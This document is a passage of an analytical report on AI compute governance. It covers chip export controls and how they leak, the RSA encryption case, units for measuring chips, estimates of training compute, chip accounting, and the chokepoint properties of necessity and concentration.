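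| Years after the ban | Accelerators without the ban | Accelerators with the ban | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 650,000 | 450,000 | 31 percent |
| 3 | 906,500 | 364,500 | 60 percent |
| 5 | about 1,114,000 | about 295,000 | 74 percent |

In this example, the ban works perfectly from the first day, but a year later the country still has more than two thirds of the chips it would have had without the ban. If it had seen the ban coming and bought an extra 200,000 chips beforehand, the shortfall after a year would be 3 percent. In practice, the gap in computing power would probably grow faster than the gap in chips, because new chips are usually faster than the ones they replace.

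A rule has to name a product, but the authority that writes it normally wants to deny a capability. Sastry and colleagues list three ways in which people were already getting around the US chip controls: smuggling, buying chips that the rules did not cover, and renting computing time from cloud providers. Buyers can also make do with larger numbers of weaker chips. All of these reduce the ban's effect, though only smuggling violates it.

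How much access must be denied depends on the capability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes between denying a rival country an AI ecosystem, meaning the economy-wide benefits of using AI widely, and denying it a frontier system that it could use as a weapon. It concludes that the US controls had worked reasonably well for the first purpose but would be unlikely to achieve the second. This is largely because a country left with 300,000 accelerators instead of a million can serve less than a third as many users, but can still carry out a training run that needs 100,000.

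### Effective exclusion

A single measure, effective exclusion, can account for these complications. If an actor would have obtained an amount C without the control and actually obtains an amount A by all routes, effective exclusion is 1 − A/C, the share of C that it fails to obtain.

*Illustration 4.* Without a control, a country would have obtained 1,000,000 H100-equivalents over two years, importing 900,000 and making 100,000 at home. A control then ends all legal imports. Smugglers bring in 100,000, companies rent another 150,000 abroad, and domestic production rises to 250,000. The country ends up with 500,000, so effective exclusion is 50 percent. An official who counted only imports, which fell from 900,000 to 100,000, would report that the control was 89 percent effective. That figure is correct for imports but overstates how much computing power the country lost.

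Substitutes may also perform below their rated specifications. If poor software limited domestic chips to 60 percent of their rated performance, the country would have 400,000 useful H100-equivalents, compared with 960,000 without the control, and effective exclusion would rise to 58 percent.

The larger problem is C, the number of chips a country would have bought without the control. Investigators can at least try to count smuggled, rented and domestic chips, but they can only estimate C. Suppose the country in the illustration is known to have obtained 500,000 chips. If it would otherwise have obtained 700,000, effective exclusion was 29 percent. If it would have obtained 1,500,000, it was 67 percent. Purchases before the control are a poor guide because demand changes. The US controls of October 2022 came only weeks before the release of ChatGPT, which led companies in many countries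 to order far more accelerators than before. Estimates of how well chip controls work therefore depend heavily on a guess about demand, and they are easier to compare when that guess is explicit.

### The RSA algorithm

The standard example of failed exclusion is RSA, an encryption method that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and made public in 1977. The US agency most concerned was the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones.

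The NSA reviewed applications for public research grants that touched on its work, and it approved the one that later funded Rivest's development of RSA. According to Corrigan-Gibbs's (2014) history of the dispute, the NSA complained in an internal account that the proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Denying access in advance works only if someone recognizes in time what needs to be restricted.

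In August 1977, *Scientific American* described the method, and the inventors offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope. They received 7,000 requests. The best-known threat had come a month earlier, when an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineering society that was about to hold a conference on the subject, warning that publishing work on encryption could break arms export laws. Meyer pointed to articles by Martin Hellman of Stanford rather than to the MIT work. His warning had some basis in practice. Export law covers technical data as well as equipment, and the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes officials applying it to open scientific meetings on the ground that foreigners might attend.

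The conference went ahead in October and the government did nothing. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that a Senate committee found Meyer had acted on his own initiative. *The Wonderful World of Bob and Alice* (2023) dates the mailing of the RSA reports to December 1977 and links the wait to alarm in the defense agencies. On that account, the dispute delayed RSA by about four months.

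Later efforts were not much stronger. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, tried to get Congress to restrict encryption research, but the bill did not pass. He then set up a system for researchers to voluntarily submit papers for review before publication. By Wallerstein's count, the reviewers had examined about 46 papers by 1982 and objected to two. The system lasted about a decade, and Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it collapsed as the uses of encryption multiplied.

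So the government never tested whether a strong law could have kept RSA secret. A law like the one on atomic secrets, which a defender of controls might say would have overcome the political failure, would have had to take effect before August 1977, when thousands of readers learned the idea. Even then, secrecy could have prevented copying but not independent discovery. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had developed the same algorithm in 1973, as End Software Patents' *RSA patent* notes. His work stayed classified until 1997, but the MIT researchers found the method for themselves four years after he did.

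Patent law did exclude some people from RSA after publication. MIT's patent allowed it to stop anyone in the United States from making, using or selling devices that used the algorithm. The patent applied only there because, according to an account quoted by the cryptographer Bernstein, the inventors lost the foreign rights by publishing before they filed. RSA Security, the exclusive licensee, stopped enforcing the patent in September 2000, two weeks before it was due to expire. For about 17 years after the patent was granted in 1983, the algorithm was therefore free to use abroad but not in the United States. This is what one would expect from Romer's point about the legal system, but a restriction meant to protect national security would need to do the opposite. Sastry and colleagues worry that rules on information could likewise hold back domestic and law-abiding AI developers while foreign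 ones carry on.

The NSA most feared that foreign governments would encrypt messages it could no longer read, but this came more slowly than the algorithm itself. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that good encryption became available but there was little demand for it outside governments, and that less foreign traffic became unreadable than the agency had projected. Inman is not a neutral judge of his own record. But if he is right, the counterfactual problem arises here too, because if Congress had passed his bill, the slow spread of encryption would have looked like proof that the law was working.

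The NSA had more success with standards than with secrecy. The Data Encryption Standard was a government-approved method that banks used widely. The NSA pressed IBM to shorten its keys from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56, which reduced the number of possible keys by a factor of 256 compared with 64 bits. Vendors seldom used methods outside the national standards, so a weak standard kept stronger encryption off the market without a ban.

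### Chips abroad, rented time and published weights

A chip already sold abroad is rival, but the exporting government can barely exclude anyone from using it. The government can punish the exporter and refuse the next license, but it can't switch the chip off. Ansari argues that export controls work only if someone can check who is using a chip after the sale, notice when traders divert chips through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing or combining many weaker chips. The controls themselves don't provide these abilities. On the scale used here, excludability is medium for new sales, because some chips still reach restricted buyers, and low for chips already sold.

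A change in chip design might improve that second rating. BIS has asked the public for technical ways to prevent exported chips from working together in the large numbers needed to train a dangerous model. Such a limit would give the authority some control over hardware it doesn't hold and can't reach. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls export controls a blunt instrument because they also block legitimate buyers, and interprets the BIS request as a sign that officials recognize this. Researchers disagree about whether such limits are workable, with doubts about confidentiality and how easily the limits could be circumvented. Sastry and colleagues add that a remote "kill switch" would create security risks. Hardware limits would also apply only to chips made after their introduction, so they too would leave existing chips unaffected.

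Rented computing time is the best case for excludability, because the provider keeps the chip and can end access at any moment. Ending access doesn't undo past work, however, and a customer who has saved a partly trained model can take it elsewhere. One provider's refusal also doesn't exclude the customer from the market. If a banned customer applies to five providers under a false name, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of detecting the deception, the chance that all five refuse is only 33 percent. Excludability is therefore high for a single provider but medium for rented computing in general, unless providers share what they know or an authority coordinates them.

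Weights that a developer has published rate low on excludability because, as with the RSA report, nobody can recall the copies. The developer also loses control over the conditions of use. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights were public, with one GPU and $200. Anyone running published weights still needs chips, so a control on chips can limit how many copies someone runs at once, but it can't reliably stop a person who needs only a few.

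### Whether denial speeds up the search for substitutes

Denying access can also weaken the ability to deny it later, because it gives those excluded a reason to find alternatives. Hwang warned in 2018 that a country worried about its access to chips would fund methods that need fewer of them. Sastry and colleagues argue that cutting China off from American technology gives it a stronger economic reason to build a supply chain with no American part in it. That would be extremely difficult, but if China succeeded, the United States would lose the ability to govern AI there through compute. Sastry and colleagues call this outcome decoupling.

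The reply is that developers were already looking for substitutes. Sastry and colleagues argue that a legal threshold on training runs would encourage research into more efficient algorithms, but that the incentive for this research is already very strong, because a better algorithm lets any developer do more with the chips it has. This is persuasive, since a company with a million accelerators gains as much from doubling its efficiency as from buying another million.

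The objection is weaker still because algorithms are nonrival. If a developer cut off from the best chips publishes a more efficient method, its better-supplied competitors can adopt it too, and the gap between them remains. The developer can narrow the gap only with methods that it keeps to itself or that help it more than its competitors. This reasoning applies only if the aim is to keep one country behind another. If the aim is to keep a dangerous capability out of reach altogether, more efficient methods defeat the control no matter who invents them.

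The reply is much weaker for chips. A company that can buy the best accelerators has little commercial reason to buy worse ones from a domestic supplier. A ban gives that supplier customers it could not otherwise have won, along with the revenue and experience it needs to improve. Some governments would subsidize domestic chips even without a ban, and how much a ban adds to that effort in China depends on the details of its chip industry.

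The United States restricted exports of encryption products through the 1990s. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999) surveyed products made outside the country and found that development was continuing and spreading to more countries. That fits the claim that controls encourage foreign substitutes. But the paper also links the fastest growth, in products for email and private networks, to the rapid growth of the internet, which would have created foreign suppliers in any case. The survey cannot show what would have happened without the controls.

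In January 2000 the US government simplified its encryption export rules. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), officials reviewed products before sale, required reports after export, and kept the right to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern. *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, a George Washington University page about its 1999 survey, claims that the survey "arguably" contributed to the change. In effect, the government stopped trying to deny encryption to most foreign buyers and instead tracked who had bought it.

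If a control speeds up substitution at all, its value depends on timing. Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute controls may affect when an actor gets a capability more than whether it does.

*Illustration 5.* Suppose a country would take twelve years to make its own equivalent chips if it could keep buying foreign ones, but only eight under a ban. The ban would halve its computing power for those eight years, but foreign governments could then no longer threaten to cut off its chips in years nine to twelve. An authority that expects the most dangerous systems to appear within eight years has good reason to impose the ban now. One that expects them in year ten might do better to keep allowing sales and impose the ban when it is needed, provided that it can act quickly then and that the country has not stockpiled enough chips to make the ban irrelevant.

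## Whether amounts can be measured: quantifiability

Effective exclusion is one amount of computing power divided by another, so calculating it requires measuring both. Sastry and colleagues write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified".

In a footnote, Sastry and colleagues distinguish the capacity of hardware, which is how many operations a chip or cluster can perform each second, from training compute, which is the total number of operations used to train a particular model. An authority can determine capacity from the hardware, but to calculate training compute it must also know how many chips ran, for how long, and at what share of their capacity. Sastry and colleagues consider capacity useful for governing hardware and training compute useful for deciding which models a rule applies to. They add that methods for measuring training compute are not yet fully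 standardized.

### Units for hardware

A chip's datasheet gives its peak speed, which *Transformative AI and Compute* describes as what the chip could do under ideal conditions. The peak depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each value. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. The US executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold for clusters at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second but did not name a precision, so the threshold could mean 100,000 H100s at 16 bits or 50,000 at 8 bits.

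US export rules avoid the ambiguity with a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the operation. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and the 2 is there because each step is two operations. An H100 performs about 500 trillion steps per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is about 2 × 500 × 16, or 16,000. At 8 bits it performs about twice as many steps, so its TPP is the same. Since October 2023, US export rules have restricted data-center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, along with some weaker chips that have high performance for their area.

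Researchers more often use H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit rate by that of an H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's in-house accelerator, the seventh-generation TPU, performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. If a chip doesn't support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit rate.

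Both units rate a chip only by how fast it can do arithmetic. They leave out how fast it can fetch the numbers it needs from memory, called memory bandwidth, and how fast it can exchange results with other chips. Several Nvidia chips show how much these omissions matter.

| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1 | 141 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB on the H100 |
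| H800 | 1 | Slower links to other chips than the H100 has |
| H20 | 0.15 | Higher memory bandwidth than the H100 |

The H20 is the most important case. Nvidia designed it for the Chinese market after the rules tightened in October 2023, and its TPP of about 2,400 was well below the limit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States stopped the sales in April 2025. That is only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at inference because of its memory bandwidth. The article puts all of China's legal purchases of foreign accelerators at about 460,000 H100-equivalents. Counting each H20 as one H100, as someone interested only in inference might, would raise that total to about 1.7 million.

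Regulators noticed the problem too. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the US government now required a license for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth.

### When memory sets the limit

To produce each token of an answer, a language model normally has to read all of its active weights from memory. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* works through the case of a model with 1.6 trillion weights, stored in one byte each, running on 20 H100s. One token takes about 3.2 trillion operations, two for each weight. At peak speed the chips would finish the arithmetic in about 0.05 milliseconds. But their combined memory bandwidth is about 60 terabytes per second, and reading 1.6 terabytes at that speed takes 27 milliseconds. The chips spend nearly all their time waiting, and they use about 0.2 percent of the arithmetic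 capacity on their datasheets. (The calculation assumes a peak of 3 × 10^15 operations per second for each chip. With the 2 × 10^15 that Epoch AI uses, the figure would be about 0.3 percent.)

A company with many users can avoid most of this waste. Once a chip has read the weights, it can use them for hundreds of users' requests at once, so the slow read happens only once per batch. In this example, the arithmetic would take as long as the reading with a batch of about 500, though other limits, such as the links between chips, would probably apply first. Still, two organizations with 20 H100s each could differ a hundredfold in how much text they produce, while every hardware register would list them as equal.

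How engineers arrange chips also affects how much work a cluster can do. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform, reported in September 2025, which divides inference between two groups of chips, one for the part that needs the most memory and the other for the part that needs the most arithmetic. Both groups spend less time idle, so the cluster gets more done with the same peak FLOP/s and bandwidth.

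Epoch AI acknowledges that its unit, the H100-equivalent, does not perfectly reflect real differences in performance. In November 2026 it published an alternative measure for inference that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks with many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year by this measure, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An authority that tracked only H100-equivalents would have recorded the 2.6-fold growth.

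Hardware can still be measured. Datasheets also list memory bandwidth, and an authority can record several specifications for each chip as easily as one. It can't, however, add the chips up into a single total that is right for every purpose. H100-equivalents are a reasonable unit for training, which is mostly limited by arithmetic when the cluster is well built, but a poor one for comparing how many users two countries could serve.

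### Estimating a training run

There are two usual ways to estimate training compute. From the hardware side:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average. The rest is lost while they wait for memory, other chips or repairs.

*Illustration 6.* A developer trains a model on 20,000 H100s for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). Each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, and utilization is 35 percent. The run therefore uses 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 million, or about 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. An outsider who knew everything except the utilization might reasonably guess anything from 25 to 50 percent. The table shows how this range affects the compute estimate for this cluster and for two others running for the same time.

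| H100s | 25 percent | 35 percent | 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.8 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 20,000 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 5.4 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^25 |
| 40,000 | 7.8 × 10^25 | 10.9 × 10^25 | 15.6 × 10^25 |

The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the revoked US order required developers to report models above 10^26. The 20,000-chip run lies between the two thresholds whichever guess is right, so a factor-of-two uncertainty doesn't change which rules apply to it. The choice of guess does affect whether the EU rule applies to a run on the smallest cluster, and whether the US rule would have applied to one on the largest. Error in the estimate matters only near a threshold, but developers have a reason to be near one, because a run that stops just short of it avoids the obligations.

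A cluster's capacity can sometimes rule out a training run of a given size without any guess about utilization. At 16-bit precision, 20,000 H100s could not perform 10^26 operations in less than 58 days even at full speed. If inspectors knew that a cluster of that size had existed for only a month, they could rule out such a run. If it had existed for 90 days, they could not, because it could have performed up to about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. Sastry and colleagues likewise say that a cluster's specifications show whether it could have trained a given system.

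The second method starts from the model and uses the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per weight per token. In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released enough information about its DeepSeek-V3 model to try both methods on the same run. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule therefore gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek reported that the main training run took 2.66 million hours of H800 time. At their 16-bit peak, the chips could have performed 9.6 × 10^24 operations in that time, so their utilization was about 34 percent, very close to the figure assumed in the illustration.

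The agreement is encouraging, but each method works well only for someone who knows details that come from the developer. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the chip's peak is twice as high, and utilization measured against that peak was only 17 percent. An outsider who knew about the 8-bit arithmetic and applied the usual 35 percent to the 8-bit peak would have overestimated the run by a factor of two. Someone who applied the six-operations rule to all 671 billion weights would have been wrong by a factor of 18.

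Measuring hardware capacity therefore rates high for a chip that an authority can identify, since the specifications are public. Training compute rates low on the same scale, apart from the upper limit that capacity sets, because the number of chips, the days and the token count all depend on the developer's own account. (Who reports these figures and who checks them is a question about frontier laboratories.)

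### Whether training compute is the right thing to measure

A quantity can be measured accurately and still be the wrong basis for regulation. A threshold on training compute, for example, uses compute as a proxy for how dangerous a model is.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is the best available first filter for deciding which models deserve scrutiny. It correlates with a model's capabilities and so with its risks. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, whereas capabilities can be tested only once a model exists. Outsiders can check the figure to some extent. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also leaves small developers alone. But Heim and Koessler argue against using compute alone to decide what a developer must then do about the risks.

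Sara Hooker (2024) concludes in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that thresholds in their present form are shortsighted and likely to fail. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that policymakers who rely on thresholds overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

Part of this disagreement goes away once it is clear what happens to a model above the threshold. If the developer has to notify a regulator and run some tests, including a harmless model adds little burden, and a crude filter may be good enough. Heim and Koessler have this use in mind. But their reply doesn't work for dangerous models below the threshold, which get no scrutiny. The US order seems to reflect the same worry, because it set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological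 sequence data, a thousand times lower than the general one.

Over time, a fixed threshold also becomes too low to single out frontier models and too high to catch the growing number of models that reach a worrying ability with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 50 times the EU threshold. Frontier training compute usually grows about fivefold a year, so it takes about two and a half years to grow that much, and the threshold then covers many models nowhere near the frontier. Raising the threshold would fix this problem, but it would also exempt more of the models that reach a worrying ability with less compute.

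The compute needed for a given ability falls as developers find better algorithms and better data. DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of the EU threshold, yet its developer reported results comparable with those of the leading closed models of the time. Covenant-72B roughly matched Llama 2 70B with half as many training tokens. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI judged that training and inference were becoming efficient enough for smaller, cheaper models to match the current frontier quickly. If the requirement fell threefold a year, an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take less than 10^25, the EU threshold, a little over two years later. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this fall as the main pressure on any agreement to limit AI, because a lower requirement lets more actors break the agreement. None of these comparisons is well controlled, since results on public tests can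 reflect training aimed at the tests, so the speed of the fall is much less certain than its direction.

Heavier computation at use also weakens the link between training compute and ability, even when algorithms do not improve. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and it must do this computation for every question. DeepSeek turned V3 into a reasoning model, R1, which it released in January 2025. On a 2024 mathematics competition for high school students, V3 answered 39 percent of the questions correctly and R1 answered 80 percent. DeepSeek later put the cost of the additional training at $294,000, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour. That implies about 147,000 chip-hours, or about 5 percent of what V3 took. A regulator who looked only at training compute would have seen almost no difference between the two models. The growth in agentic inference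 capacity in 2026 suggests that developers expect to use much more compute when running models, which thresholds on training compute would not count.

One response is to count all the compute that contributes to a model, including later rounds of training and the production of artificial training data. That would help only slightly with R1. The compute used to answer a user's question belongs to that question rather than to the model, and the same model may be harmless with little compute and dangerous with a lot. For that part of the risk, the more useful measure is probably the capacity of the hardware that someone controls, the first of the two quantities.

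### Accounting for chips

To measure how much capacity someone controls, an authority needs to know where the world's chips went. Nuclear inspectors have a method for this kind of question. At the start of a period they measure the plutonium in a plant, add what comes in, subtract what goes out, and compare the result with what they find at the end:

unaccounted for = starting stock + additions − removals − final stock

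The result is almost never exactly zero because measurements have errors, so the question is whether it is too large for error to explain. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that a bomb could be made.

*Illustration 7.* A plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, and its measurements are accurate to 1 percent. The normal error is then 80 kilograms, ten times the 8 kilograms that inspectors treat as enough for one bomb. A thief could take 8 kilograms, and the accounts would look the same as in any other year.

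Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium in solution, which has to be weighed and sampled, because they are separate objects that people can count, much as inspectors count sealed fuel rods. If every accelerator had a serial number in a shared registry, the unexplained remainder would be a list of missing chips. No such registry exists, though Sastry and colleagues propose an international one. For now, researchers have to estimate both sides of the account from financial data, so their figures are uncertain, like the plutonium measurements in the illustration.

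Epoch AI's data are the best public attempt to count AI chips and identify their owners. To estimate production, Epoch AI splits Nvidia's reported revenue among chip types, using the company's comments to investors, and divides each share by an estimated price. To estimate ownership, it relies on Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data-center revenue, then splits that half using analysts' estimates and the customers' spending. It assigns all of Google's and Amazon's own chips to Google and Amazon. Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Those figures are in H100-equivalents, not physical chips, and "traced" overstates the method, because Epoch AI inferred ownership by dividing up revenue and did not track the chips themselves.

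Of the remaining 4.5 million H100-equivalents, Chinese companies own 1.12 million and 3.36 million are under "Other". Most owners under "Other" are grouped together rather than hidden. They include dozens of smaller cloud companies, businesses that run their own models, national laboratories, and projects sponsored by governments outside the United States. Epoch AI's FAQ names CoreWeave, a cloud company, as the largest of the smaller providers in this group. CoreWeave is publicly traded and publishes its power capacity every quarter. From those figures, Epoch AI elsewhere estimates that CoreWeave held about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which would be a quarter of "Other".

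That estimate also shows how accurate the measurement can be when a company discloses some data. CoreWeave reported 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts a year later. The added capacity works out to 1,472 watts per chip, including the rest of the server. For 2025 CoreWeave published only megawatts, so Epoch AI converted them into chips and estimated that 781,000 H100-equivalents were in operation. It then checked the figure against the ratio of computing power to electricity at a large data center in Abilene, Texas, which implied 734,000, about 6 percent less. On this report's scale, quantifiability here is medium, because the measurement is good but depends on a document that securities law required the company to publish.

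The 3.36 million figure is therefore not the size of a secret stock. It isn't a firm upper limit on one either, because errors in the account are as large as anything an inspector would be looking for.

The first source of error is the estimate of how many chips were produced. Nvidia's chief executive said that the company had shipped 3 million chips of its Blackwell generation outside China by October 2025, and 4 million of the previous generation, Hopper. Epoch AI's model estimates 2.54 million and 4.3 million. ChinaTalk takes one Blackwell B200 as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so Epoch AI's Blackwell count is lower by more than a million H100-equivalents, and its higher Hopper count offsets only 300,000 of that. Timing is another source of error, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to the firm that assembles the servers, and the chips may take months to reach a working data center.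 At the end of 2025 Nvidia also held $21 billion of inventory, which the ownership figures omit. Epoch AI also leaves out some chips, such as those Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, because there are far fewer of them than of Google's or Amazon's.

Ordinary mistakes also distort these estimates. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) found that it had not subtracted Oracle's chips from "Other", which had inflated that category by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of the world total. If the figure of 3.36 million dates from before the correction, about 30 percent of it was counted in error. The correction is as large as the hidden stock that Koopmanschap and Barten think possible. It also equals a hundred sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, the size at which sites start to escape detection by satellite. An estimate based on revenue and average prices cannot reveal one such site,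 because it would hold only 0.05 percent of the world total.

Estimates of smuggled chips have the same weakness, although in this case the missing chips are known to exist. Two weeks after the Oracle correction, Epoch AI added an estimate that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in violation of US controls. Its median estimate of official Nvidia sales to China since 2022 is 400,000. The smuggled chips seem to have gone mostly through server assemblers and small cloud companies in Asia, so in the original account they would have looked like legitimate sales to "Other". ChinaTalk's separate estimate for the same two years is about 452,000. Its median for 2025 alone rose 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000, after news broke that US prosecutors had accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting Nvidia servers, so the estimate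 depends heavily on which smugglers get caught.

Estimates of larger totals are more reliable. ChinaTalk adds its smuggling figure to legal imports and domestic production and gets about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, around 9 percent of a world total of 20 million. Epoch AI later used customs records to estimate where chips had ended up since 2022, and put China's share at about 10 percent and the United States' share at 72 percent. The two estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk took many of its sales figures from Epoch AI, and they cover different periods. ChinaTalk's full total for China is 2.8 million, including about 1 million that Chinese companies rent abroad. The rented amount is the least certain component, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. A colleague who worked backwards from what Chinese models need for training and use also arrived at 2.8 million.

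OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest, so even a perfect register of ownership would list almost nothing under either name. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) set out to estimate how much capacity five leading developers use, separately from who owns it. A regulator who wants to know who could train a large model needs this data on use, and much of it is in cloud providers' private records.

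These totals also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's database showed more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Its figures that spring, which ran to the end of 2025, showed about 20 million. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs, a tenth of the total stock at the end of 2025. If 22 percent of the world's capacity stays outside the list of named owners while the total doubles, the unlisted amount doubles too.

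A registry could stop the problem from growing by recording each new chip as it left the factory. It would do much less for the 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had bought before 2026. Their owners would have to declare them, and an inspector could check whether the declarations were complete only against the rough account above.

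## What else a chokepoint needs

An authority can find, withhold and count an input and still gain almost no control over AI. The backup diesel generators at large data centers, for example, do well on detectability, excludability and quantifiability. They show up in satellite images, and a government could withhold them by refusing air-quality permits and learn their number and size from the permit applications.

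If a government banned backup generators, a data center would stop whenever the grid failed. But developers save copies of a model throughout training, so they would restart from the latest copy when the power came back. If outages and restarts took up 2 percent of the time, a 90-day training run would take about 92 days. Some owners would avoid even that delay by installing batteries or a second grid connection. Losing half the accelerators would stretch the same run to about 180 days, and the developer could not buy a substitute.

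### Necessity

An input is necessary if people who lose it can't soon do the same thing another way. Generators don't meet this test. Necessity can be measured by degree, as the share of output an actor would lose if it lost the input and switched to the best substitute. Multiplying this by effective exclusion, the share of the input that a control actually keeps from the actor, gives a rough estimate of how much the control reduces the actor's output.

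*Illustration 8.* A ban keeps 90 percent of backup generators away from a developer, who would lose 2 percent of its output without any. The ban costs the developer about 1.8 percent. A much leakier control keeps only 50 percent of accelerators away, but the developer could train almost nothing without them, so it loses about 50 percent. The leaky control does nearly 28 times as much. (The calculation assumes that output falls in proportion to the input, which is reasonable for accelerators but not for a small part without which a whole machine stops.)

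Sastry and colleagues argue that frontier models depend on compute, but they make that argument separately from the four properties, and their grid has no row for necessity. Ansari partly includes necessity in quantifiability, describing compute as quantifiable because operations are a measurable proxy for what a model can do. This combines two claims: that compute can be measured, and that the measurement indicates what a model can do. The diesel that a generator burns can also be measured, but the amount doesn't indicate what a model can do.

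Necessity also changes over time. According to Sastry and colleagues, compute governance works better when a capability takes a lot of compute, when compute is expensive, and when using a lot of it requires a large data center. Better algorithms, cheaper chips and training across several sites are slowly weakening all three conditions. An input can also be necessary even when no particular way of getting it is. Frontier developers need accelerators, but a developer with enough money can buy them instead of renting them from a cloud provider.

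### Concentration

A concentrated supply chain makes AI chips easier to detect, withhold and count. To find out where chips went, an authority can ask a few manufacturers for shipping records instead of searching the world for buildings. A refusal to sell has more effect when the buyer has few other sellers to try, and a count of chips is more likely to be complete. Sastry and colleagues consider whether a dishonest factory might make "ghost chips" that never enter a registry, as some people make guns without serial numbers at home. They think this is unlikely because it would be so hard to build an untracked fab anywhere near the state of the art. Inspectors could also put instruments on the manufacturing equipment in existing fabs, or look for unexplained purchases of materials.

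A chokepoint needs few suppliers, and it must also take a newcomer a long time to replace one that refuses to sell. A town with one bakery has a concentrated bread market, but a second bakery could open within months. Sastry and colleagues describe the chip supply chain as inelastic, meaning that nobody can increase output quickly, and note its high barriers to entry.

They also acknowledge that these facts could change. Rivalry is more durable because it comes from the chip itself rather than from the market. If twenty foundries in twenty countries were equally good, each chip would still be rival, and whoever held it could still keep everyone else from using it. But no government could keep chips out of a country by persuading two or three firms, and a registry would need twenty governments to cooperate. Compute's high grades for excludability and quantifiability in the 2024 grid therefore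 depend partly on concentration, which the grid treats as a separate property.

Some governments want a less concentrated market. Competition authorities in Britain and the United States have looked into increasing competition in chips and cloud services. If they succeed, buyers will probably get lower prices and regulators will have less leverage.

### The power to watch and the power to cut off

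Political scientists were studying this kind of leverage in other industries before the compute criteria existed. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that global networks tend to form around a few hubs, because newcomers join where most others already are and because large operators have lower costs. Businesses build the hubs for efficiency, and states later find ways to use them to coerce others. A state that controls a hub may be able to watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. It may also be able to stop others from using the hub, the chokepoint effect.

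The panopticon effect resembles detectability, and the chokepoint effect resembles excludability. Hubs are a form of concentration, and they are necessary in the sense that others find them hard to avoid. Quantifiability has no counterpart. A government can cut a bank off from the world's payments without measuring anything first, whereas compute regulators have to distinguish a very large training run from a university's experiment. The account also requires the state to have legal or physical control over the hub, and domestic laws and institutions that let it use that control. Neither condition is among the compute criteria.

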